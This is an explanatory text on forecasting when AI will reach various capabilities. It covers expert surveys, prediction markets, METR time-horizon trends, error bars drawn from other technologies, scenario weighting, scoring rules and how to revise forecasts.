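Suppose the question is whether AI will be able to complete a year-long software project unaided by the end of 2032. Each person first answers alone, so that a confident colleague doesn't sway the others. They estimate the probability that AI will have this ability by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2032, for example, and then the dates by which that probability will reach levels such as 10%, 50% and 90%. The two sets of answers often conflict. Someone who gives a 20% chance by the end of 2032 but names the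 end of 2033 as the 50% date implies that the chance rises by 30 points in one year.

Everyone then writes down their reasons, reads the others' and revises. This can settle a disagreement, for example if one person assumed that the AI could ask its employer questions and another didn't. The forecaster combines the revised answers, usually with one of two formulas. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

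p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool averages their logits instead:

logit(p) = w₁ logit(p₁) + w₂ logit(p₂) + … + wₙ logit(pₙ)

The weights add up to 1, and logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), as before. With three people and equal weights, the results can differ a lot:

| Three people's answers | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2%, 30% and 70% | 34% | 21% |
| 0.1%, 30% and 70% | 33% | 9% |

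If the sceptic lowers their forecast from 2% to 0.1%, the linear pool barely changes, but the logarithmic pool falls by more than half. That fall would be justified if the sceptic had good grounds for odds of a thousand to one. Hardly anyone can have such good grounds for a forecast about AI in 2032, so the linear pool or the median is usually safer.

Both formulas have the opposite fault when people have different evidence. If three people each give 80% for unrelated reasons, the combined answer should be higher than 80%, but both formulas return 80%. Some forecasters correct for this by multiplying the pooled logit by a factor such as 1.5, which gives 89%. This correction is risky for AI forecasts because most panelists have looked at the same METR graph.

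More elaborate methods may not be worth the trouble. Christian König-Kersting and colleagues studied 516 algorithms for combining a crowd's forecasts, and their results cast doubt on whether anyone can predict which will do well (working paper listed in RePEc's *Report NEP-FOR-2026-07-13*, 2026). A forecaster should pick a simple rule before seeing the answers and stick to it.

### What researchers and panels expect

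The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which polls researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports a date of 2059 for the next wave, which had 738 respondents. By the following wave, a year later, ChatGPT had been released, and the 2,778 respondents gave a date of 2047. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results of the latest published wave as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Those researchers answered in late 2024, so their opinions are already two years old.

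These dates depend on some statistical choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each set, then average the curves. For the 2023 date, AI Impacts did this with 1,714 answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that both steps involve judgment calls. For example, someone might give a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. A simple exponential curve through those points reaches 50% after about 64 years, although this person never named a date for 50% and may think it will never happen.

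The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, surveys *superforecasters* as well as experts. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute says its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in 2022 and had them try to change one another's minds. Its current project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys 339 experts about once a month, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

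Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

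People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance by 2033 must be below 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Later waves of the panel covered risks and then benefits, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

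Anyone can make forecasts on Metaculus and revise them at any time. Sarma and colleagues report that its AGI forecasts have moved from about 50 years away to around 2030, even on questions that also require robotics skills. They also report that the central estimates of prediction markets fall in the 2030s.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a 40% chance. The price is a less reliable guide for distant events, because traders have to tie up their money for years. If they could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract with a 40% chance of paying out in six years would be worth only about 32 cents today. A forecaster who read that price as a probability would underestimate the chance by about eight percentage points.

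Who answers a survey can matter more than any of this. The 2025 AI Digest survey was open to anyone who wanted to forecast AI progress over the coming year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, 17 years earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave for a similar target. People who choose to fill in a survey about fast AI progress probably expect faster progress than people who don't.

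### How wording changes the answer

In 2023, some of the surveyed researchers estimated when unaided machines would accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer was 2047. Others estimated when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined answer was 2116.

An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes much the same point from the survey paper and asks whether respondents expect people to have such machines and barely use them for generations. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to full automation requiring deployment as well as capability. But the question is about what machines *could* do, so respondents who allowed for deployment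 were answering a different question. Respondents may also have pictured a nurse or a judge when asked about "jobs", and work done on a screen when asked about "tasks".

Neither date alone can therefore be taken as what experts believe. Sarma and colleagues find that, even for the same target, results can differ by 10 to 15 years depending on whether experts are asked for a date or a probability.

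LEAP's first results had a subtler problem with how one question was interpreted. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats the finding that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. If everyone were certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and most of the rest would choose "slow", the average answer would be 23% even though nobody thought "rapid" had any chance of being the most common choice. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected both its report and its post.

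### The record so far

On test scores and mathematics, most forecasters have been too slow:

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | 2022 | July 2025 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem: about 2054 (AI researchers) | December 2024 | September 2026 |
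| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026: 32% (Todd) | August 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026: 23% (Todd) | August 2025 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026: 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The first row comes from the persuasion tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collects most of the others. Todd's own two forecasts in the table were higher than those of most LEAP participants, and AI still passed them a year early.

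Todd reports a record FrontierMath score of 94% by September 2026. This must be on the corrected version, since errors capped scores on the original at about 67%. The forecast was too low on either version. Even LEAP's optimists were cautious about the Millennium problems. In 2025, the most confident quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave 30%.

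These errors are closer to one repeated mistake than to overwhelming evidence of bias, because nearly all the questions concern mathematics or programming, where reasoning models improved most. Anyone who missed that acceleration got them all wrong. Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, and often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends. A biosecurity study by the Forecasting Research Institute provides some separate evidence of bias. Most experts in it expected AI to cross a key capability threshold after 2030, but AI had done so by early 2025.

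Participants in the AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews, did better. Their forecasts of 2025 test scores were mostly accurate, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They follow the field closely and were forecasting only one year ahead, so these results are weak evidence about the accuracy of their median forecast of 2030 for human-level AI.

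Overestimates are common among famous people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

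The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are unusually likely to fail. Two of the four are about jobs as much as AI ability. Todd judges company leaders only slightly too optimistic, and finds that what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

Working out the growth rate that a panel's answers imply is a better check than simply moving every expert date earlier. Panels revise their views too, and a fixed correction could overshoot just as progress slows. The record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's spring survey began, so the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implied a doubling time of about seven months. That matched METR's old long-run trend, but the recent trend was much faster.

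The same panel's median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the experts in effect predicted that each doubling would soon take about two and a half years or more. At seven months per doubling, the record would reach eight hours in September 2027. METR's November results suggest that the record may already be between 4.5 and 7 hours. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert held this combination of views. Still, the panel's late AGI date seems to depend on a sharp slowdown, which makes it a poor guide for forecasters who don't expect one.

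### Forecasts by public figures in late 2026

The best-known forecasts are much earlier than the panel's. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Shane Legg, another founder, gives "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027".

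| Forecaster | Date | What has to exist | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Late 2028 to late 2029 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Google sells AI and has to justify its spending on it |
| Legg | 65% before 2028 | AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | The same |
| Sentinel | About 2028 | Superhuman AI | It watches for global catastrophes, which seem more urgent if AI is close |
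| Benaich | 2027 | Not defined | Invests in AI companies |

A forecaster's interest in the outcome is a reason to check their record and whether their forecasts are clear enough to be proved wrong. It doesn't make the forecasts wrong, and Hassabis and Legg can also see unreleased models, which most survey respondents can't. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that Benaich's report grades its own predictions every year, and that of last year's ten, two came true, five partly did and three failed. Nobody can grade "AGI 2027" fairly without a definition of AGI.

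Hassabis sets an unusually hard test, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 must derive general relativity. Almost no human could do this, so an AI might meet Legg's definition years before it passed Hassabis's test. The two founders could therefore expect the same future and still give different dates.

Averaging such dates gives a meaningless result. The midpoint of Benaich's 2027 and LEAP's 2050 is late 2038, which neither of them forecast. The numbers also describe different things. Hassabis gives a range with no probability, Legg gives a probability by one date, and LEAP gives a median that applies only if AGI arrives this century. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027, for AI that can replace the best human researchers, assumes no deliberate slowdown. The forecasts are also not independent. Two come from founders of the same company, and anyone who has moved their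 date because of METR's work at Anthropic is partly repeating METR.

These forecasts can still help narrow down when AI will be able to complete a year-long software project. A system that met LEAP's definition could complete one, so anyone who accepts the panel's view should expect AI to do so no later than AGI, and probably earlier. Legg's 65% sets no such limit, because most people can't complete that project either. Todd's finding is based on claims about the next six months, so applying it to longer forecasts is a big extrapolation. Doing so would widen Hassabis's two to three years to two to nine, which covers the whole period from late 2031 to late 2033.

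### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster can be tested on past questions right away because the answers are already known, but the model may have seen them in training or may find them through a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to doubt several claims that AI has matched superforecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoids the problem by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

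ForecastBench measures error with the Brier score, where lower is better. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081. According to the Longterm Wiki, a straight line through such results reaches the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* made a similar estimate using a different scale, on which higher scores are better. It put the best AI systems at about 31 and the top professionals at 36, and expected the AI systems to catch up in about six months. The score of 31 is an extrapolation that extends the trend in plain models and adds nine months of progress to account for the software around them. The nine-month figure was already an old estimate when the article used it.

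Metaculus has directly compared teams of professional forecasters with AI systems. The AI systems trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, so the professionals' lead seemed to grow while the models improved. But the 95% intervals overlap widely, and the models tested are now old.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked superforecasters when AI will beat them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complains that the institute's summary made them sound more bullish than the full report did, and argues for combining people with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it would benefit if clients believed this, but the argument has some mathematical support. If a person and a model make errors of the same typical size, averaging their forecasts cuts the mean squared error by:

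(1 − ρ) / 2

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, the error falls by 25%. If ρ is 0.9, perhaps because the model was trained on the same articles the person reads, it falls by only 5%.

Most of these tests cover elections, prices and other short-range questions, and models may do worse on questions about AI. On the CUSP benchmark, models scored near chance on whether scientific advances would arrive in time, and they predicted dates that were too late. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which models such as GPT-4 were much more optimistic than people about human-level AI. Because there is evidence of bias in both directions, a forecaster can't just apply a standard correction.

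No current model has a track record of forecasting five to seven years ahead, so one model's answer should count for at most as much as one ordinary panelist's. Five copies of the model shouldn't get five votes, because they would mostly repeat the same mistakes. For now, a model is probably more useful for finding comparable past cases and spotting contradictions in people's answers, since the panel can check that work immediately.

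## Setting the error bars, scoring the forecast and revising it

The easiest way to put a range around a trend is to measure how closely the line fits past data and assume that future data will fit it as closely. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite earlier research that found such ranges too narrow. They account for the noise around the line but not for the chance that the slope is wrong, that the trend is a curve, or that something will break it.

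For METR's time horizons, these four sources of error differ a lot in size:

| Source of error | Example | Difference by November 2031 |
|---|---|---:|
| Measurement noise | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, or anything from 5.3 to 66 | 1.2 doublings down, 2.5 up |
| Estimated rate | The horizon doubles every 3.6 months or every 131 days | 2.7 doublings |
| Choice of curve | Doublings take equal time, or each takes 10% longer than the last | 6.4 doublings |
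| Structural break | Growth halves in November 2028 | 5 doublings |

Five doublings is a factor of 32. More careful testing would shrink the uncertainty in the first row, but the last two rows depend on things nobody can measure yet.

### Error bars from 53 other technologies

AI's history is too short to show how far off five-year forecasts usually are, but other technologies have longer records. Farmer and Lafond collected cost data for 66 of them, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, milk and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each past date, they estimated the rate of improvement from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

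Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so if a technology gets ahead of its trend, the next forecast starts from the new position and doesn't expect a return to the old line. The variance of the forecast error is:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of the shock in one step, τ is the number of steps ahead, and *m* is the number of past steps used to estimate the drift. The τ term comes from future shocks, which add up. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of *m* noisy steps has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast repeats that error τ times, which multiplies its variance by τ². When the forecast covers more steps than the data used to estimate the drift, uncertainty about the drift adds more variance than future shocks do.

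In the backtests, squared errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could explain this by assuming that good and bad years tend to come in runs. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. These results include the errors from technologies that changed course abruptly.

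Errors may well be larger for AI. Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies that hadn't improved over their full record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known. This removed nuclear power, whose costs rose, and probably made the method look better than it was. Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, and AI time horizons are growing roughly tenfold a year, much faster than anything in the data. The fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, fell in cost by about 57% a year.

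A second method may not help much in setting the error bars. *Wright's law* predicts costs from cumulative production instead of the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that its errors are usually in the same direction as those of the date-based method, and of similar size. Forecasts that extrapolate AI progress by date and by compute will probably also have similar errors, because compute has risen over time for years, so agreement between them is a poor reason to narrow the range.

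### A worked example with task length

Suppose a forecaster has three years of quarterly time horizons (m = 12), with typical shocks of half a doubling (K = 0.5), and wants to look five years ahead (τ = 20). The variance is:

0.5² × (20 + 20²/12) = 13.3

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 3.7 doublings. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, which is 4.7 doublings, or a factor of about 25. If horizons double every seven months from 27 hours, the central forecast for November 2031 is 10,300 hours, and the interval runs from about 400 hours (ten working weeks) to 260,000 hours (130 working years). This interval does not allow for any structural break.

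Even this range is too narrow. The forecaster has to estimate K from only 12 steps, which calls for Student's *t* distribution, with its fatter tails. That raises the factor from 25 to about 31. If successive shocks are also as strongly correlated as Farmer and Lafond found, the factor is roughly 100. K is uncertain too. Their fitted relationship between speed and shock size would give a K of about 0.67 for a quantity that doubles every seven months, although this extrapolates beyond their data.

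A longer record would narrow the interval, but it would improve the forecast only if the older data describes the same process. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept falling as they used more past data, up to 16 years, which suggests that most of the technologies they studied had fairly stable rates of improvement. Time horizons seem to have started growing faster around 2024, so adding earlier years could narrow the interval but make the forecast worse.

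The method is also very sensitive to the newest measurement. It estimates the drift from only the first and last points, so an error in the last one affects both the forecast's starting level and its slope. In this example, if the latest horizon is one doubling too high, the five-year forecast is 2.7 doublings too high, a factor of more than six. Fitting a line through all the points reduces this problem, as does testing the newest model more thoroughly. Such testing was hard to do in January, when METR (2026) called its own intervals "still very wide".

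### Mixing four cases

The formula assumes a single process with a single underlying rate. A forecaster who thinks the process itself may change can describe several cases, give each a weight and combine them. Here are four, all starting from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026:

| Case | Time per doubling | Horizon in November 2031 |
|---|---|---:|
| Recent rate | 3.6 months | 2.8 million hours |
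| Older rate | 7 months | 10,300 hours |
| Compute slowdown | 7 months for two years, then 14 | 1,700 hours |
| Research acceleration | 2.4 months (1.5 times the recent rate) | 900 million hours |

The slowdown case uses the rule from Whitfill and colleagues that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. They have also released a web app that converts any projected path for compute into a path for the horizon. In the acceleration case, AI's contribution to research grows beyond the level that METR estimated at Anthropic this autumn. The two cases rest on incompatible theories, because the model behind the slowdown rule rules out a runaway acceleration driven by AI systems doing research. The weights on the cases therefore depend on a judgment about which theory is right, as well as about future spending on chips.

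Each case still needs a range of its own. Because the cases already cover uncertainty about the rate, using the full formula would count it twice. Keeping only the K²τ term gives a standard deviation of 2.2 doublings. The table shows the results for three sets of weights:

| Weights (recent, older, slowdown, acceleration) | 10% chance of less than | Median | Chance of at least one work-year | Chance of at least a 40-year career |
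|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious: 15%, 40%, 40%, 5% | 530 hours | 7,500 hours | 73% | 24% |
| Balanced: 35%, 30%, 20%, 15% | 1,100 hours | 160,000 hours | 85% | 53% |
| Fast: 45%, 15%, 10%, 30% | 3,200 hours | 3.5 million hours | 92% | 76% |

The median changes by a factor of more than 450 between the cautious and fast weights, while the chance of at least a work-year changes by only 19 percentage points. The balanced median is especially unstable because it falls in the gap between the slow cases and the fast ones. Moving five points of weight from the older rate to the recent one triples the balanced median. For a forecaster who must publish one number from such a mixture, the probability of passing a useful threshold is therefore a better choice than the median.

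An unlikely scenario can largely determine the tails of a forecast. All four cases assume that progress continues. If the forecaster adds a 10% chance that the horizon doubles once more and then stays at 54 hours, and scales down the other balanced weights accordingly, the 10th percentile falls from 1,100 hours to 54. The chance of a horizon of at least a work-year falls only from 85% to 76%. Whether to give a stall a 2% or 10% chance is a matter of judgment, but the choice matters a great deal to anyone planning for the low end.

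These figures are for a 50% success rate on software tasks that a computer can check. To forecast performance at work, the forecaster would apply the discount for practical ability within each case before mixing the cases, since the gap between performance on these tasks and at work may shrink faster in some cases than in others.

### Official scenarios

Governments have mostly published scenarios without weights. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe the OECD's four, which combine expert interviews with trend extrapolation. Each has a simple rule for how task length grows:

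- **Progress stalls:** task length doubles once more and then stops growing.
- **Progress slows:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- **Progress continues:** doubling times stay the same.
- **Progress accelerates:** each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The experts consulted had little confidence that they could predict progress to 2030. Because the scenarios have no probabilities, almost no outcome could be evidence against the scenarios.

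The rules can still be checked against later measurements. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, when GPT-5 had the longest horizon, at 137 minutes, and software horizons had been doubling every seven months. The stalled scenario would level off at 274 minutes, which Claude Opus 4.5 passed in November 2025, three months before the paper came out. By November 2026, the continuing scenario gives about 10 hours and the accelerating one 12 to 15, while METR measured 27. This comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then, but the 12 hours it measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, on an earlier version, was also well above every OECD scenario for that month.

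This doesn't rule out the slower scenarios, since progress could stall or slow from its present level. But it suggests that the range was too narrow at the start, because all four scenarios began from a seven-month doubling time. That was the right long-run average, but the recent rate was already faster.

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the acceleration figure is also arbitrary. In their projection, the capability would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and in 2037 with no acceleration. A forecaster who gives weight to the accelerating scenario should therefore spread that weight over several rates of acceleration.

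The OECD also stops its extrapolation at tasks of about one month, counted round the clock (730 hours), because it expects time horizons to lose their meaning beyond that. The balanced mixture gives a 93% chance of exceeding that limit by November 2031. The OECD's caution is reasonable, and it is another reason to report the chance of passing a threshold instead of a time horizon of millions of hours.

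The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* takes a similar approach. It describes five futures, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and combines these with other uncertainties, such as whether AI remains controllable, how widely people use it and whether countries cooperate. This is helpful for policy but makes the scenarios harder to use in a capability forecast. Someone could think fast progress is likely and still give a low probability to one of the fast scenarios because it also assumes, say, poor international cooperation.

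The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, isn't an independent check on the OECD's range, because the OECD's scenarios contributed to the report's assessment, according to the OECD web page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which also summarises them. Members of the report's writing team also gave input to Hobbs and colleagues.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

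The detailed scenario with the best-documented test is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It described month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence and included many numbers that people could check later. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored it in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They measured the pace of progress relative to the scenario, so a pace of 65% means that ten months brought 6.5 months' worth of the predicted progress.

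| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. A preliminary analysis in July 2026, using more data, put the figure at about 75%, and Todd gives a range of 70–90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they published every prediction and result and reported that the scenario had been too fast.

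The exact percentage depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they consider a worse guide. The curve that the group published for 80% time horizons also contained an error. Actual horizons grew at 66% of the pace of that curve, but at 104% of the pace of the curve the group had meant to show, which came from a central run of the model.

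The measure that mattered most to the scenario was how much AI speeds up software research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that this speed-up was smaller than they had predicted. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. Both judgments rely on uncertain estimates of how much AI helps researchers. A forecast's score for its first year can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in the second.

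Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 seemed to fail much sooner. Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, but by 5 March, less than two months later, considered that much too low and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours. The best measurement was still only 12 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents had built things like a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

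Eight months later METR measured up to 27 hours, close to the January median and far from the March guess. Judged by published measurements, the January forecast was good and abandoning it was a mistake. Cotra may still have been right in March about the underlying ability. The March forecast was for tasks like those in the old test, and Cotra doubted that METR could make enough long ones to measure it.

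Earlier in 2025, ryan_greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress that year fairly compelling. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, the best model that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. The first measured horizon above eight hours came with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about six months late. The eight-hour figure illustrated fast progress and was not a median forecast, but having it written down made it possible to conclude in August that the fast case had become less likely.

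Todd checked his own intervals as well as his medians. Of five formal forecasts, three were on course to land inside their intervals and two were much too slow. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time, so five results can't show much about calibration.

*AI 2027* and the eight-hour expectation predicted progress that was too fast, while the forecasts Todd missed predicted progress that was too slow. The cases are few and cover short periods, but because the errors go in both directions, they don't support moving every forecast earlier or later by a fixed amount. Wider intervals would have helped with both kinds of error.

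### Scoring probabilities and intervals

A forecaster needs a scoring rule chosen in advance, because almost any forecast can look good in hindsight. For yes-or-no questions, the usual choice is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would be able to write a publishable mathematics paper by the end of 2026, and later counted that milestone as reached, so the forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score proves little, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

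Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 90% gives 0.25 (lower is better). Scoring rules with this property are called *proper*, and Nguyen and Fithian used a set of them to compare ways of estimating time horizons.

For a range, the interval score adds a penalty for missing to the width of the interval:

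(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance outside the interval)

Here *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and α is the probability the forecaster assigned to values outside it. Cotra's January interval for the longest time horizon was 15 to 40 hours, with a 40% probability of a value outside it, so α is 0.4 and the penalty is five times the distance from the interval to the result. Measuring in doublings makes sense because an error from 10 hours to 20 is as serious as one from 100 to 200. The interval is 1.4 doublings wide. If the final result is 27 hours, it lies inside the interval and the score is 1.4. If it were 100 hours, it would lie 1.3 doublings above the upper end, and the score would be 1.4 + 5 × 1.3, or about 8.

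A much safer interval of 10 to 100 hours would score 3.3 in both cases. That is better than 8 but worse than 1.4, so the rule discourages ranges wide enough to cover any outcome.

Checkpoints before 2032 can be scored much sooner, but they are not all independent tests. Twelve quarterly forecasts, each looking one year ahead, overlap so much that they cover less than four years in total. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts also overlapped, so they simulated many artificial histories with the same overlaps to see how large the errors could be by chance alone. Forecasts for different AI benchmarks can also miss together, because one unexpectedly good model can exceed all the forecasts at once.

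### Revising without chasing each new model

A forecaster who never revises wastes evidence, but one who revises after every release mostly follows noise. The procedure below is a compromise:

1. Set the dates for revision in advance. Every three months is enough.
2. Before each date, write down the result expected in each case, with a range.
3. When the result arrives, allow for measurement error before changing the estimate of current ability.
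4. Adjust the weights according to how well each case predicted the result.
5. Rebuild the cases only if a trigger named in advance has occurred.
6. Record the old forecast, the new one and the reasons for the change.

For step 3, a simple formula is:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (measurement − old estimate), where w = s² / (s² + n²)

Here *s* is the uncertainty in the old estimate and *n* is the noise in the measurement, both as standard deviations. For example, extending the older trend from Claude Opus 4.5 gave about 6.8 hours for February, but METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.8 doublings higher. METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours implies noise of about 0.93 doublings. If the forecaster's uncertainty was half a doubling, *w* is 0.22, and the estimate should rise by only 0.18 doublings, to 7.7 hours.

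The same shift would have raised Cotra's year-end median from 24 hours to about 27. The close match with METR's November figure is partly luck, and the formula leaves out evidence like the C compiler. But when a measurement has an interval that wide, forecasters should treat most of the surprise as possible noise until another model's result confirms it.

For step 4, suppose that in November 2027 the best horizon is 216 hours, three doublings above today's. The recent rate predicts 3.3 doublings for that year and the older rate 1.7. The slowdown case also predicts 1.7, because its slowdown hasn't started, and the acceleration case predicts 5. If a typical error is 1.1 doublings, Bayes' rule changes the balanced weights as follows:

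| Case | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recent rate | 35% | 54% |
| Older rate | 30% | 25% |
| Compute slowdown | 20% | 17% |
| Research acceleration | 15% | 5% |

After a year of data, the older rate still has a quarter of the weight. The data also can't distinguish the older rate from the slowdown, since the forecasts for the two are identical until late 2028. To tell them apart, the forecaster has to watch chip sales, company finances and the size of the largest training runs.

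The triggers in step 5 should be events that the current cases don't allow for or that would undermine their assumptions. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would require rethinking slower scenarios: AI systems completing multi-week software projects by themselves, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both need a resolution rule, because people could disagree about what "substantially" means, for example. The list should also include triggers for slower progress, such as two years without a larger training run.

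The AI Futures Project follows part of this procedure. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced a tentative plan to revise the group's forecasts every quarter and listed the reasons for each change. The group made the larger November revision outside that schedule, in response to one report. A surprise that big can justify an unscheduled revision, but a cautious forecaster would have set a date for checking it against the next independent measurement.

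The record kept in step 6 can also help show whether a forecaster is reacting too slowly to evidence. Forecasters who have used all their evidence shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision. Two revisions in the same direction mean little, since that happens by chance half the time. Five in a row happen by chance only about one time in 16, so the forecaster is probably reacting too slowly and should ask which case deserves more weight.
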